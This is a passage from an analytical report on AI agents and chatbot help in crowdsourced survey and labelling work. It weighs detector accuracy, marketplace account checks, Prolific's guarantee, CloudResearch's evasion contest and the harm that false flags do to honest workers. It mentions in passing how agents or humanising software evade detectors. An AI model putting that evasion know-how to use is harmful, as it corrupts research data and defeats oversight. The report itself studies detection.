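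The main uncertainty is how many agents the detector misses. One of the five agents in the test was Prolific's own and the others were well-known commercial products, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch an agent built to earn money undetected. For 1% of Prolific's submissions to have come from agents, the detector would have had to miss 96% of them. That seems unlikely, although a single successful trick could spread quickly among people who sell accounts. Gordon and colleagues also recruited only people with high approval ratings, so a requester who lets anyone in might see more automation.

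Zhang and colleagues used their own tests and also found little sign of agents on Prolific. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, calls the threat "more hypothetical than empirical" for now on the platforms researchers use, but says the capability is real and will keep improving. Gordon told Retraction Watch much the same, and wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

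### Correcting a failure rate

The failure rates in Zhang and colleagues' study, from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, are much higher than the 0.04% and 1% above, partly because genuine people sometimes fail the tests. In the summarising experiment on Prolific, the researchers corrected for such errors. They subtracted the false-positive rate from the observed rate, then divided the result by the difference between the detection rate (the share of machines caught) and the false-positive rate.

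If the tests catch every machine and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, the 6% failure rate on Prolific implies a machine share of (6 − 2.4) / (100 − 2.4), or about 3.7%. The 41% failure rate on MTurk implies a share of about 39.5%. The correction makes a large relative difference only when the failure rate is low.

The false-positive rate is uncertain because it is based on only five failures among 211 people. The next table shows the calculation repeated with the lowest and highest plausible rates.

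| Observed failure rate | If 1% of people fail | If 2.4% fail | If 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (Prolific) | 5.1% | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 41% (MTurk) | 40.4% | 39.5% | 37.9% |

In the Prolific sample, 12 of 200 submissions failed, and ordinary false positives would account for about five of them. The Prolific figure is uncertain even before allowing for chance in the sample, and the true share of machine-made submissions could easily be zero.

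Assuming perfect detection can also make the estimates too low. When a person helped ChatGPT Atlas through the survey, the tests caught only 67% of its runs. If they caught all machine-made submissions at that rate, the corrected estimates would be 5.6% for Prolific and 60% for MTurk.

A bigger problem is that the formula applies the 2.4% failure rate of the 211 people who took the survey in person to honest people at home, and counts any failures above that rate as machine-made submissions. If honest people at home failed 6% of the time, the corrected figure for Prolific would be zero.

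Suppose that of 100 submissions on a marketplace, 10 come from agents, 30 from people who paste in answers from elsewhere, and 60 from people who behave as they would in a laboratory. The tests flag every submission from the first two groups and one or two from the third, so the failure rate is about 41%. The corrected estimate is then that 40% of submissions are machine-made, when the true figure is 10%.

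Three studies on MTurk tested for different things and flagged very different shares of the work. Gordon and colleagues looked for software operating the browser and flagged 11% to 16% of submissions. Zhang and colleagues also tested for suspicious typing and pasting, and flagged 41%. Xu and Malkin used rules designed to catch people using chatbots, and flagged 83.7% of participants. The figures may differ because a minority of submissions were fully automated and many more came from people pasting in text. But the studies recruited their participants differently and at different times, which could also explain the differences.

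Zhang and colleagues say that some of the failures may have come from people who didn't follow the rules. They also think it unlikely that many agents slipped through, given how the experts' agents fared. In a commentary on the paper, Tchernichovski and Jacoby read the results more strongly, as documenting that AI agents are "already corrupting" the surveys on which societies rely. The data show that many submissions on some platforms look wrong, but a failed test isn't enough to show that an agent was responsible.

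### Capability and prevalence

Much of the public argument about how many submissions are machine-made goes back to the agent that Westwood built in 2025. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a logically coherent answer came from a person. The agent supports this claim well, but the claim is only about what software can do. Later papers argued over whether anyone was actually using such software to earn money.

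In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) thought they had found signs of machine-made responses in data from 39 Prolific participants. The participants did a Posner cueing task, a standard test of attention that measures how quickly people react to something on a screen. A person's reaction times usually have three features: most are fairly quick but a few are very slow, they vary more in conditions where the person is slower on average, and each tends to resemble those just before it. The researchers simulated a crude bot by drawing random numbers from a bell curve, which have none of these features, and found that several participants' reaction times looked rather like the bot's.

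The suspicious signs didn't all appear in the same participants. Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested that some bots might be more sophisticated than others, but this could also be chance. If each feature were missing in 5% of ordinary people, checking 39 people for three features would give about six false alarms.

In *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, Chetverikov (2026) reanalysed the data, compared them with results from a similar task done offline, and concluded that the concerns were unfounded. Chetverikov also argued that building a bot for a single experiment wouldn't be worth the money. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team accepted the main criticism, that the three signs weren't enough to establish that bots had taken part. But they stood by their general warning and presented videos of bots completing three typical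 kinds of experiment. They had made these bots by prompting alone, which weakens the argument about cost. The videos are evidence only of what bots can do, so the exchange ended with no confirmed case of a bot in the original data.

Westwood and Frederick (2026) published a reply to Van der Stigchel and colleagues subtitled "Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial". According to Zhang and colleagues, the reply reports an initial audit that used typing speed and pasting to detect AI on one platform. Westwood and Frederick also projected that AI assistance in 4.4% of responses would inflate a survey estimate by 2.3 percentage points.

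So few responses can have that effect only if they differ greatly from the rest. The shift in a percentage equals the share of assisted responses multiplied by the gap between assisted and genuine answers, so the gap here would have to be about 52 percentage points. If 30% of genuine answers were yes, for example, about 82% of assisted ones would have to be yes. A gap that large can occur on questions that chatbots strongly tend to answer one way, but it won't occur on every question. With the same gap and the 1% share reported by Sehgal and colleagues, the estimate would be off by about half a percentage point.

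Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this line of work conflates three things: a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that maintains a marketplace account and takes surveys on its own. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder because the agent must also build up a believable history and avoid the marketplace's own monitoring, and Rothschild and colleagues point out that nobody has shown it happening at scale. The distinction is sound, but their threshold for concern may be too high, since someone who logs in to twenty bought accounts by hand and leaves the surveys to an agent could do plenty of damage with only the second kind.

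Gordon and Rothschild's second complaint is that Westwood and Frederick did not say they had used established methods to discourage chatbot use before reporting their rate, so it was probably higher than a typical researcher would see. Gordon and Rothschild helped write the paper they cite for those methods. This objection has some merit, since suspected use in Xu and Malkin's small groups fell from 8% to zero after a request not to use AI. But the 9% in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* came from studies that had already tried to deter cheating.

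Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding the agent's code, and Westwood and Frederick for not providing their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. Without these, other researchers can't tell whether the reported rate reflects AI use or a flaw in the method. Gordon and Rothschild's own study has the same serious problem, because it depends on a detector that Westwood says outsiders can't examine. Both sides had a reason for secrecy, since publishing the agent or the detector could help people cheat, but readers have to take much of their work on trust.

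The reply discloses that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise the company. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's papers, received the reply in February 2026 and rejected it in May. The authors then posted the submitted version online.

Westwood and Gordon disagree less about how common machine-made submissions are than the titles of their papers suggest. Westwood has said that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common kind of fraud, and Gordon accepts that AI agents can complete surveys. They differ mainly about how long human rushing will remain the most common kind.

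### Labelling jobs

Nearly all of these figures come from surveys or psychology experiments, and none of the studies gives a separate rate for ordinary labelling. The closest is Sehgal and colleagues' 1%, which covers everything the workers did on Prolific, including labelling. The language model used to classify the conversations had a category for evaluation and annotation, but the reported results combine it with personal answers and attitudes. The main analysis also leaves out submissions that took more than two hours, which would exclude some long labelling sessions.

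The best direct measurement of chatbot use in something like a labelling job is still the 2023 summarising task, in which about a third of workers used a chatbot. That task was closer to a worst case than to an average. The spam in Scale AI's project for Google shows that labelling companies have had serious trouble too, but reports of it don't give a rate.

Chatbot use could be more or less common in labelling than in surveys. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, longer and better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT, and labelling batches can be long. But deciding whether a comment is toxic takes a few seconds, less time than copying it into a chatbot. A chatbot would save a worker time only on harder items, such as comparing two long answers about tax law, or when the worker pastes in fifty comments at once. With an agent, the worker doesn't have to copy anything, so the easy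 jobs that aren't worth doing with a chatbot may be the most attractive to automate fully.

In labelling, a rate per submission can also overstate the share of labels that are machine-made. One submission might contain 50 labels, and Sehgal and colleagues would count it as assisted even if ChatGPT had supplied only one of them. If 1% of submissions were assisted, and those typically had help with 10 labels out of 50, only 0.2% of all labels would be assisted.

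The concentration of AI use among a few workers matters more, because labelling jobs often rely on a small group. A survey of 1,000 workers will include about 50 of the 5% who use AI most, so its result will be close to the average. If 20 workers share a labelling job, there is a 36% chance that none of them belongs to that 5%, and a 26% chance that two or more do. Two requesters using the same marketplace in the same week could therefore get very different datasets, one clean and one badly affected, and neither could tell which they had from the marketplace average.

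Prolific's monitoring has so far produced little evidence about labelling. Its check for chatbot help works only on free-text answers, so it can't detect a worker who asks ChatGPT which button to click. Haycraft Mee lists the check for agents as available with three tools for running surveys and experiments, and the 0.04% presumably comes from those. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* now also lists Task Builder, the company's labelling tool, so Prolific should soon be able to report how often it detects agents in labelling jobs.

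## How marketplaces screen accounts, guarantee quality or withdraw

A requester usually sees a worker for one task, but the marketplace can follow the same account through hundreds. The marketplace can also check who opened the account, compare its behaviour from month to month, and close it, while requesters can do very little of this themselves.

### Opening an account

Prolific requires each new worker to have a mobile number registered in their country of residence, photo ID from that country, and a PayPal account there in exactly the same name, according to its *Verification and Onboarding Guide*. It doesn't accept internet phone numbers. The worker must be in the country at the time, can't use a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), and may only ever have one account. Prolific permanently bans workers whose ID contradicts the age, country or gender they gave when joining the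 waiting list.

According to *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025), the worker next records a live video selfie, which software compares with the ID, and then takes an entry study that checks for failed attention checks, ignored instructions and signs of chatbot use. Prolific invites only 13% of the people on its waiting list, and 55% of those pass, according to its *Methodological Justification Pack*. About 7% of applicants therefore get an account, although most of the others are never invited to take the checks.

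These rules would block much of the account trade. A worker in Nairobi can't open a Canadian account without a Canadian's face, documents, phone number and PayPal account, and a scripted bot can't pose for a video. But a Canadian who passes every check can hand over the password afterwards, collect the pay and send half of it to Nairobi. AlgorithmWatch's reporters heard from a worker with such an arrangement. The ban on VPNs would make this harder, but the worker might get round it by remotely controlling a computer in the owner's home.

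Prolific reports that fewer than 0.1% of fraudulent identities pass its supplier's ID check. That figure covers forged documents and impostors, but not people who verify their own identity and then lend out their account.

Verasight, which runs a survey panel in the United States, also compares what people say about themselves with public records. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* lists what the company checks for, including a phone number from a major American carrier, details that match records such as the voter file, a steady location, and answers about age and family that don't change implausibly between surveys. These checks make a false identity much harder to maintain. The approach would be difficult to copy on a marketplace with workers all over the world, because many countries don't publish such records.

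None of these checks stops a verified person from using ChatGPT. The entry study might catch someone who uses it that day, but not someone who starts a month later.

### Keeping an account

Prolific also demands new video selfies without warning. Denison says workers have one hour to respond. Prolific suspends anyone who fails the check and makes anyone who misses the deadline repeat the entry process. The check is a serious problem for someone who has bought an account outright, since the seller has no reason to come back for a selfie. It is a smaller problem for someone who shares the earnings with the owner, because the owner wants the account to stay open. It doesn't affect workers who run an AI agent on their own accounts.

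Prolific's limits make fraud by AI agents slower and harder to expand, but they don't remove the motive. Denison argues that agents have little to gain because each account can take only one study at a time and very fast work risks rejection, so an agent would earn no more than an honest worker. That is true per account, but the agent's owner could do another job while it worked. At Prolific's minimum rate of $8 an hour, an agent that found six hours of studies a day would bring in $48, less its running costs.

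A ban deters cheating more if the worker can't easily come back. Someone who recruited strangers to open Prolific accounts would need about 14 applicants for each account approved, if the recruits were accepted at the average rate. This difficulty raises the value of an account in the earlier formula for a cheater's profit. If a $1 task is worth automating on a $30 account until the chance of a ban reaches 2.8%, the limit on a $300 account is about 0.3%. Strict entry checks therefore make later checks more effective, even if the later checks miss most of the cheating.

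Amazon Mechanical Turk was more lenient, telling workers on its blog that using robots or scripts would typically bring a warning and that repeated violations might lead it to close their accounts. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* reports that hundreds of workers lost access in May 2024, probably because of a fault in Amazon's payment system. The number of closed accounts is therefore an unreliable measure of cheating.

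### Records across many tasks

Marketplaces learn much of what they know about workers from requesters. Prolific gives each worker a quality score that falls with every rejection, and excludes those whose score drops too low. Denison expects this to quickly remove people who keep using ChatGPT. But the 21 heaviest users in Sehgal and colleagues' data averaged about 217 assisted submissions each, and requesters rejected only 0.4% of assisted work. At that rate, the average heavy user would have had fewer than one assisted submission rejected over the whole period.

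Approval rates have the same weakness. Xu and Malkin admitted only workers who had more than 98% of their past work approved, and on MTurk they also required at least 100 approved tasks. They still suspected that 83.7% of the MTurk workers who took their ordinary survey had used a chatbot.

Sehgal and colleagues recommend that marketplaces combine warning signs from many studies. To see why this could work, suppose two workers each make 500 submissions with written answers. One never uses a chatbot, and the other uses one for 5% of submissions. Prolific says that its check on written answers flags 0.6% of genuine responses and 78.9% of AI-assisted ones. At those rates, the honest worker would collect about three flags and the other about 23. Investigating everyone with ten or more flags would catch almost every worker like the second, but only about one honest worker in 1,000. Investigating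 everyone with at least one flag would include 95% of honest workers.

The calculation assumes that false flags are random, but someone who always drafts answers in a word processor may trigger the same check repeatedly. The method also needs a long record, so it can't do much about new accounts. Denison says Prolific already investigates workers who repeatedly fail its checks, even if requesters approve the work. But in surveys, Prolific has this information only if requesters switch the checks on.

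### Prolific's two detectors

Prolific released its check for chatbot-written answers in May 2025 and its check for AI agents in February 2026. The first looks for behaviour such as pasting and switching tabs while a worker writes an answer. The second combines more than 20 signals, including mouse movements and pacing, and works with any type of question. Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* says both checks are on by default in AI Task Builder, its labelling tool, and available in three tools for surveys and experiments.

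Only the second check is useful for most labelling, because the text check doesn't cover multiple-choice answers. Prolific also advises against using the text check for very short written answers or tasks that require outside research. Requesters who run a labelling page on their own website can't use either check.

Haycraft Mee says that 98.7% of the answers the text check flags are AI-assisted. This figure, called precision, depends on how common AI-assisted answers are. Prolific also reports that the check classified 88.4% of all answers correctly. Together with the detection and false-positive rates above, this implies that slightly more than half of the answers in the test were AI-assisted. Prolific puts the share on its marketplace below 1%. At exactly 1%, only 57% of flagged answers would be AI-assisted.

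The difference matters because Prolific's *What to do with flagged responses?* recommends rejecting submissions with a "low" authenticity rating after a brief manual review. That rating may be more reliable than the average flag, but a requester who takes the 98.7% at face value will probably not look hard for an innocent explanation.

Denison makes a different mistake with the same number, writing that 98.7% precision means Prolific can reliably catch people who use AI during the entry process. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It doesn't measure how many AI users the check misses, which is about one in five by Prolific's own figures.

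The check for agents got a perfect score in Gordon's test, which covered only five agents. The human participants were also easy to recognise, because Gordon recruited them from the workers with the highest approval ratings to make sure they were genuine. Such a check could easily mistake people for agents if they use a computer less skilfully or in an unusual way.

Prolific's internal audits are even harder to interpret. Prolific says that a September audit flagged 0.99% of participants for AI-generated answers and that the figure for January 2026 was below 0.1%. It may have removed most of the offenders in between or counted differently, but it has not published the January report. Both figures are far below the 13.5% of workers in Sehgal and colleagues' study who used ChatGPT for help with at least 2% of their submissions. Those workers all used ChatGPT weekly, which explains part of the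 gap but not most of it.

Prolific also presents its overall rejection rate of 0.5% as a sign that it removes bad workers before they reach a study. That may be partly right, but the rate would also be low if requesters failed to notice AI-assisted work.

### The 100% Human Guarantee

Since 31 March 2026, Prolific has backed its detector with a money-back guarantee. One of its pages is titled *Get 100% human participants or twice your money back*, and its help page offers double the cost of any AI agent that its study checks miss. Requesters don't have to make a claim, and there is no limit on the total.

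Prolific's guarantee is much narrower than its title suggests. Prolific pays only if its own check for agents gives the submission a "low" authenticity rating. A "mixed" rating doesn't qualify. Nor does any other evidence, however strong, including a flag from the text check, another company's detector or the requester's own suspicion.

The promise makes sense only if "miss" refers to the checks before the study, such as the ID check and account monitoring. On that reading, the guarantee compensates requesters when an agent gets past those checks but the final one catches it. It doesn't cover the more worrying case in which every check fails.

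Under the *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, Prolific pays in credit for its own platform, not cash, and can change or end the offer at any time without notice. Requesters in Brazil, Italy and Spain are ineligible. The terms cover only studies hosted on Qualtrics, a survey tool, whereas the help page also includes Task Builder and two others. Requesters relying on the guarantee for a labelling job may need to ask Prolific which version applies.

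The two documents may also differ on the size of the credit. According to the help page, the credit is twice the whole cost, including Prolific's fee. The terms could mean that Prolific doubles only the worker's reward and credits the fee once. For a submission with a $3 reward and a $1 fee, the credit would be $8 under the help page and $7 under that reading of the terms.

The guarantee costs Prolific very little. Its detector has flagged 0.04% of submissions, according to Haycraft Mee. If those cost as much as the average submission, double refunds come to about 80 cents for every $1,000 that requesters spend on eligible studies. A less sensitive detector would make the guarantee even cheaper, so the offer is not evidence that the detector catches every AI-generated submission, although Prolific could lose far more from a scandal than it would save that way.

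The guarantee also lets requesters reject a flagged submission and still receive double its cost in credit, so a false alarm benefits the requester while leaving an honest worker unpaid.

### CloudResearch and its contest

CloudResearch began by improving access to other companies' workers, including through its Approved Group, a list of MTurk workers it had vetted. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation as evidence that this kind of vetting improves data, although CloudResearch's co-founder Litman co-wrote the evaluation. Using the company's tools did not by itself ensure good data, since Zhang and colleagues recruited the MTurk sample that had a 41% failure rate through CloudResearch.

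CloudResearch now also runs its own marketplace, Connect. According to its *AI-Agent Detection in Survey Research*, Connect checks government ID, looks for signs that identify a device, and permanently bans workers it catches using AI. Recognising devices helps expose people with several accounts, but it can't detect a chatbot open on a worker's phone. CloudResearch also sells a survey tool, Engage, which records each session, including mouse movements.

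CloudResearch tested Engage on more than 500 survey responses from AI agents and more than 500 from people. The survey came from market research for Kellogg's and asked about pictures of fire eaters. The company reports that Engage detected every agent and flagged fewer than 1% of the people. Ordinary attention checks would have missed most of the agents, since 91.6% of them passed all four, compared with 88.4% of the people.

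The company says it evaluated the answers without knowing which came from agents. It combined the signals with a logistic regression, a statistical model that learns from examples how much weight to give each signal, but it doesn't describe testing the model on a separate set of answers. If it fitted and tested the model on the same answers, the result overstates how well the model detects agents.

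An outside contest could settle some of these doubts. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* (2026) offers $50,000 to anyone who builds an agent that can evade its detectors. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mixes 500 people with 500 agent runs, keeps the record of which is which, and counts both the agents caught and the people wrongly flagged. CloudResearch plans to repeat the contest every three months and has promised to publish the full results.

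In its announcement, CloudResearch expected the first results within weeks of late May. Paris's July slides, *The Bot Olympics* (2026), still list the first round as under way and give no scores. The contest page, CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics*, shows only "Coming Soon".

The design is better than a company test, but its human participants come from Connect. CloudResearch has already vetted these people and uses data from Connect workers to improve its detectors, so the false-positive rate could be higher among workers from elsewhere. MIT could fix this by recruiting from several marketplaces.

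An unclaimed prize would also be weaker evidence than CloudResearch suggests. The company compares its contest to the magician James Randi's $1 million prize for proof of the paranormal, which nobody ever won. But a person with an undetectable agent may prefer to keep it secret and profit from it. An agent that ran on 20 accounts, completed ten surveys a day on each and made a profit of $1 per survey would earn $73,000 in a year. The prize is more likely to attract researchers and hobbyists, whose agents may or may not be as good as those of professional cheats.

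### Companies that supply AI developers

Some AI developers buy data from companies that organise the workforce for them. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the firms that recruit people to train models, and reports that the newer firms sell curated workforces and expert annotation. A curated workforce ought to contain fewer cheats than a site that almost anyone can join, but Scale AI's record shows that buyers can't assume this.

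The clearest failure is the spam in the company's project for Google, which Inc. reported in 2025. The report covers only the period up to April 2024 and gives no spam rate, so it is poor evidence of how much spam the company's work contains today.

The trade in accounts on Outlier, Scale AI's labelling site, suggests that its later monitoring worked better than its entry checks. One man complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so he must first have obtained 40 working ones. Outlier's pay also varies by country, which gives people one reason to buy foreign accounts. Paying everyone the same would remove that reason, but doing so at American rates would cost the company much more.

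Interviews and qualification tests can show that an applicant knows enough chemistry, but not that the same person will be doing the work a month later. Marketplaces therefore have to keep checking workers' identities and the quality of their work after hiring.

A developer that buys finished labels is less able to check them than a requester who recruits workers directly. The developer needs to know which worker gave each label before it can compare workers' answers with a model's, as in the peer prediction method, and it needs records from the task page to look for pasted text. A careful buyer would therefore ask for anonymous worker IDs, timings and individual labels in the contract.

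### Incentives

In the short run, marketplaces profit from bad work that nobody notices, and they have to spend money to find it. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, for example, requesters paid Amazon a fee on top of each worker's reward, but only for work they approved.

Requesters may leave in the long run. Prolific has made quality its main selling point, so it has a stronger commercial reason to remove cheats than a marketplace that competes on price. In *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), Prolific's chief executive says that usable answers cost $8.26 per person from companies with their own workers and $74.43 from marketplaces that draw on many suppliers. Those figures come from the study Prolific funded and depend on a strict quality threshold. A 2023 comparison, which Prolific also cites, put the cost of a high-quality respondent at $1.90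 on Prolific, $2.00 through CloudResearch and $4.36 on MTurk. Better screening appears to save requesters money in both comparisons, but the amounts differ widely.

The companies' commercial interests can also affect which figures they advertise, even if those figures are accurate. CloudResearch sells screening for other companies' surveys and says that 30–40% of online survey responses are fraudulent or unusable. In its July slides, it reports rates of 32%, 18% and 22% on three unnamed platforms, with an average of 27% across the 1,962 people tested. Prolific mainly sells access to its own workers and stresses that AI agents are rare among them.

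The next table sets the companies' own accuracy figures beside what outsiders have found.

| Detector | Company's own result | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's check for agents | Caught all 125 agent runs and flagged none of 124 people | Westwood told Retraction Watch that outside researchers can't test it |
| Prolific's check on written answers | Catches 78.9% of AI-assisted answers and flags 0.6% of genuine ones | Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of assisted submissions included fixed answers, which it doesn't examine |
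| CloudResearch's Engage | Caught all of 500+ agent runs and flagged under 1% of people | The MIT contest had no published scores in July 2026 |

Outside studies offer more support for the companies' screening of workers than for their detectors. In a 2026 preprint included in Prolific's summary of the research, Kay and Vlasceanu flagged almost nobody on Prolific or Connect as an AI, compared with about 9% on Qualtrics. Zhang and colleagues also flagged fewer submissions from Prolific and Connect than from Clickworker, a marketplace that also offers labelling, although the difference between Connect and Clickworker could easily be due to chance.

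A better test would cover the whole system. A marketplace could let outside researchers run agents on a few dozen genuine, verified accounts without telling its detection team which ones, then let the researchers publish how many agents the marketplace caught and how long that took. Rothschild and colleagues say critics should show that agents can survive on a real marketplace, but anyone who tried this without permission would risk a ban, as Denison points out. Prolific could remove that risk by agreeing to such a test.

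### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon, by contrast, closed its marketplace, Mechanical Turk (MTurk). It stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026 and assured existing users that the change would not affect them. About four weeks later it announced that the site would close on 30 September. Its only explanation was that the decision followed "an assessment" of the kind it regularly makes of its services. The notice didn't mention bots, chatbots or the quality of the work.

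News reports linked MTurk's closure to AI. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) acknowledges that Amazon gave no specific reason, but connects the closure with AI's growing ability to do simple data tasks. TechRepublic and The Next Web repeat that up to 46% of MTurk workers were using AI in 2023, although that figure came from the small summarising study and was not an estimate for MTurk as a whole.

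Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser with the workers' advocacy group Turkopticon, gave a more ordinary explanation. According to The Next Web, she told CNBC that MTurk had been declining for years as Amazon put less into it and workers moved to competitors. Some insurance and travel companies still depended on MTurk and had about five weeks to find a replacement.

Bad data may have contributed to that decline. MTurk had the worst results in all three recent studies that compared it with other marketplaces, and a requester who has to discard a large share of the answers has good reason to go elsewhere. But poor quality was evidently not enough to make Amazon close MTurk sooner, since it kept the marketplace open for eight years after researchers began complaining in 2018. Without figures on MTurk's customers, revenue or costs, nobody outside Amazon can say how much machine-made work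 influenced the decision.

The highest rates of suspected AI use come from a marketplace that has since closed, so they are a poor guide to what a requester will find today. Some of the people responsible may have moved to other sites, though sites with strict ID checks should be harder for them to join without help from an account owner.

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), the closure also means that requesters can no longer hire MTurk workers through SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services for labelling data and reviewing model output. Requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject work still awaiting a decision on 30 September. Amazon automatically approved any work they left undecided, as it always had.

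## Honest workers who are flagged by mistake

Suppose a check catches every machine-made submission but wrongly flags 2.4% of genuine ones, the rate Zhang and colleagues measured in person. The table shows what happens when a marketplace applies this check to 10,000 submissions.

| Machine-made share | Machine-made submissions flagged | Genuine submissions flagged | Genuine share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|
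| 0.04% | 4 | 240 | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 238 | 70% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 216 | 18% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 144 | 3.5% |

An honest worker's submission has a 2.4% chance of being flagged in every row. But if a requester rejected everything the check flagged, 70% of the rejections would be mistaken in the second row and 3.5% in the last. This policy could therefore be defensible on a marketplace where cheating is widespread but plainly unfair on one where it is rare.

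If a marketplace's strict identity checks cut the machine-made share of submissions from 40% to 1%, flags from the same detector can go from nearly always right to mostly wrong. To keep genuine work below 5% of all flags at a 1% share, the detector could flag at most about one in 1,900 genuine submissions.

Requiring a second, independent check with the same error rates would also work. Only about six genuine submissions in the second row, or 5% of the total, would fail both. But some honest workers repeatedly fail such checks for the same reason.

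### Workers at greater risk

A small group of honest workers can have a false-positive rate much higher than the average. In a hypothetical example, 5% of honest workers dictate their answers, and a check flags 30% of their submissions but under 1% of those from other honest workers. The average false-positive rate is 2.4%. After 50 submissions, someone who dictates would have about 15 flags, while most other honest workers would have none. A marketplace that investigated only workers with ten or more flags would investigate nearly everyone who dictates and almost no other honest workers.

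Dictation software can insert a whole phrase without a keystroke, so the Data Quality Hub's typing rule could flag someone who spoke every word. Autocomplete causes a milder form of the same problem, which Zhang and colleagues' typing test partly allows for.

Screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, can pick up text that is invisible on the screen, so a blind worker might follow a hidden instruction meant to catch machines. The same worker may use the keyboard instead of a mouse, and can't solve a picture puzzle. Requesters can mark hidden text so that screen readers skip it, but an agent that reads the page the same way would skip it too. These risks are inferred from how the checks work, and it is unclear how often they lead to a false flag.

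Speed checks may penalise experienced workers. Someone who has labelled thousands of comments will usually be faster than a newcomer, so a requester who discards the fastest 5% of submissions may repeatedly discard the same few people's work.

There is much more evidence on people who write in a second language, but the best-known result is out of date. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing and Information* (2025) describes the test, first published in 2023, of seven early detectors. The detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but almost none of the essays by American eighth-graders. They were less likely to flag the non-native speakers' essays after ChatGPT had improved the vocabulary.

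A newer test shows that the risk depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, four detectors flagged fewer than 1%, three flagged between 17% and 25%, and six flagged at least 88%. A requester who downloads a free detector could therefore accuse almost everyone of using AI. Editing by a native speaker lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show whether these detectors flag non-native writers more often.

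Good commercial detectors rarely mistake purely human writing for AI output. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period, which the researchers treated as human-written. But detectors also have a "mixed" category for text that combines human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that false-positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram were very low when only the "AI" label counted and much higher when "mixed" counted too.

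Detectors may flag workers who write an answer themselves and then ask a chatbot to correct their English. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of research abstracts with light AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. When the researchers disguised AI-written versions with software that makes text look human, more than 96% evaded both detectors. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram much harder to fool with the rewriting tool they tried, so the evasion rate may depend on the tool. Still, a worker who wants help with grammar may be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises AI-written answers. Flagging the first worker is a mistake if the requester's instructions allow help with grammar.

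Autistic people have complained that detectors mistake their writing for AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from general ones. With every post cut to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small, and the detector dates from 2019, so the study is weak evidence about current tools. The detector also flagged shorter posts more often, so crowdsourced answers of a dozen words may be especially likely to be flagged by mistake.

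### What a flag costs

A false flag can cost a worker the pay for a task, but the damage to their approval rate may be worse. If a labeller on MTurk has 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections, and one requester rejects a batch of 50, the labeller's approval rate falls to 95.2%. Getting back to 99% would then take 3,950 consecutive approvals.

Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, lists such mass rejections among the problems that MTurk workers brought to Turkopticon, which she joined as an organiser in 2020. Workers also reported suspensions that she attributes to faulty algorithms, and bans for sharing an internet address, which could affect two members of the same household. Marketplaces have good reason to check for shared addresses, because one person running several accounts leaves the same trace.

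Suspended workers may also lose access to money they have already earned. 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work* reports that about 30 people told Turkopticon they had suddenly lost access to their MTurk accounts. One of them was Krista Pawloski, whose biggest source of income was MTurk. She thought she had up to $200 in her account but couldn't log in to check. Some workers also couldn't get records they needed for their tax returns.

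The cause of those lockouts is unknown, so they aren't evidence that Amazon mistook these people for bots, but they show how a mistaken suspension would harm a worker.

A mistaken suspension would cause some workers serious financial harm. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the trade union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, many of them working for AI companies' contractors. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, so a two-week suspension would cost a typical worker $870. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial obligations.

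The closest thing to an error rate for suspensions comes from outside labelling. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform had later cleared them. The second figure is comparable to the last column of the table above because both are shares of the people a system accused, not of everyone it checked. It relies on workers' own reports and would miss innocent people who never got a hearing.

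### Appeals

On both MTurk and Prolific, a worker who disputes a rejection normally starts by writing to the requester, who can reverse it. Complaining is often not worth the worker's time. At $8 an hour, ten minutes is worth $1.33, more than a $1 task pays. Many workers will give up, so a check that draws few complaints may still make many mistakes.

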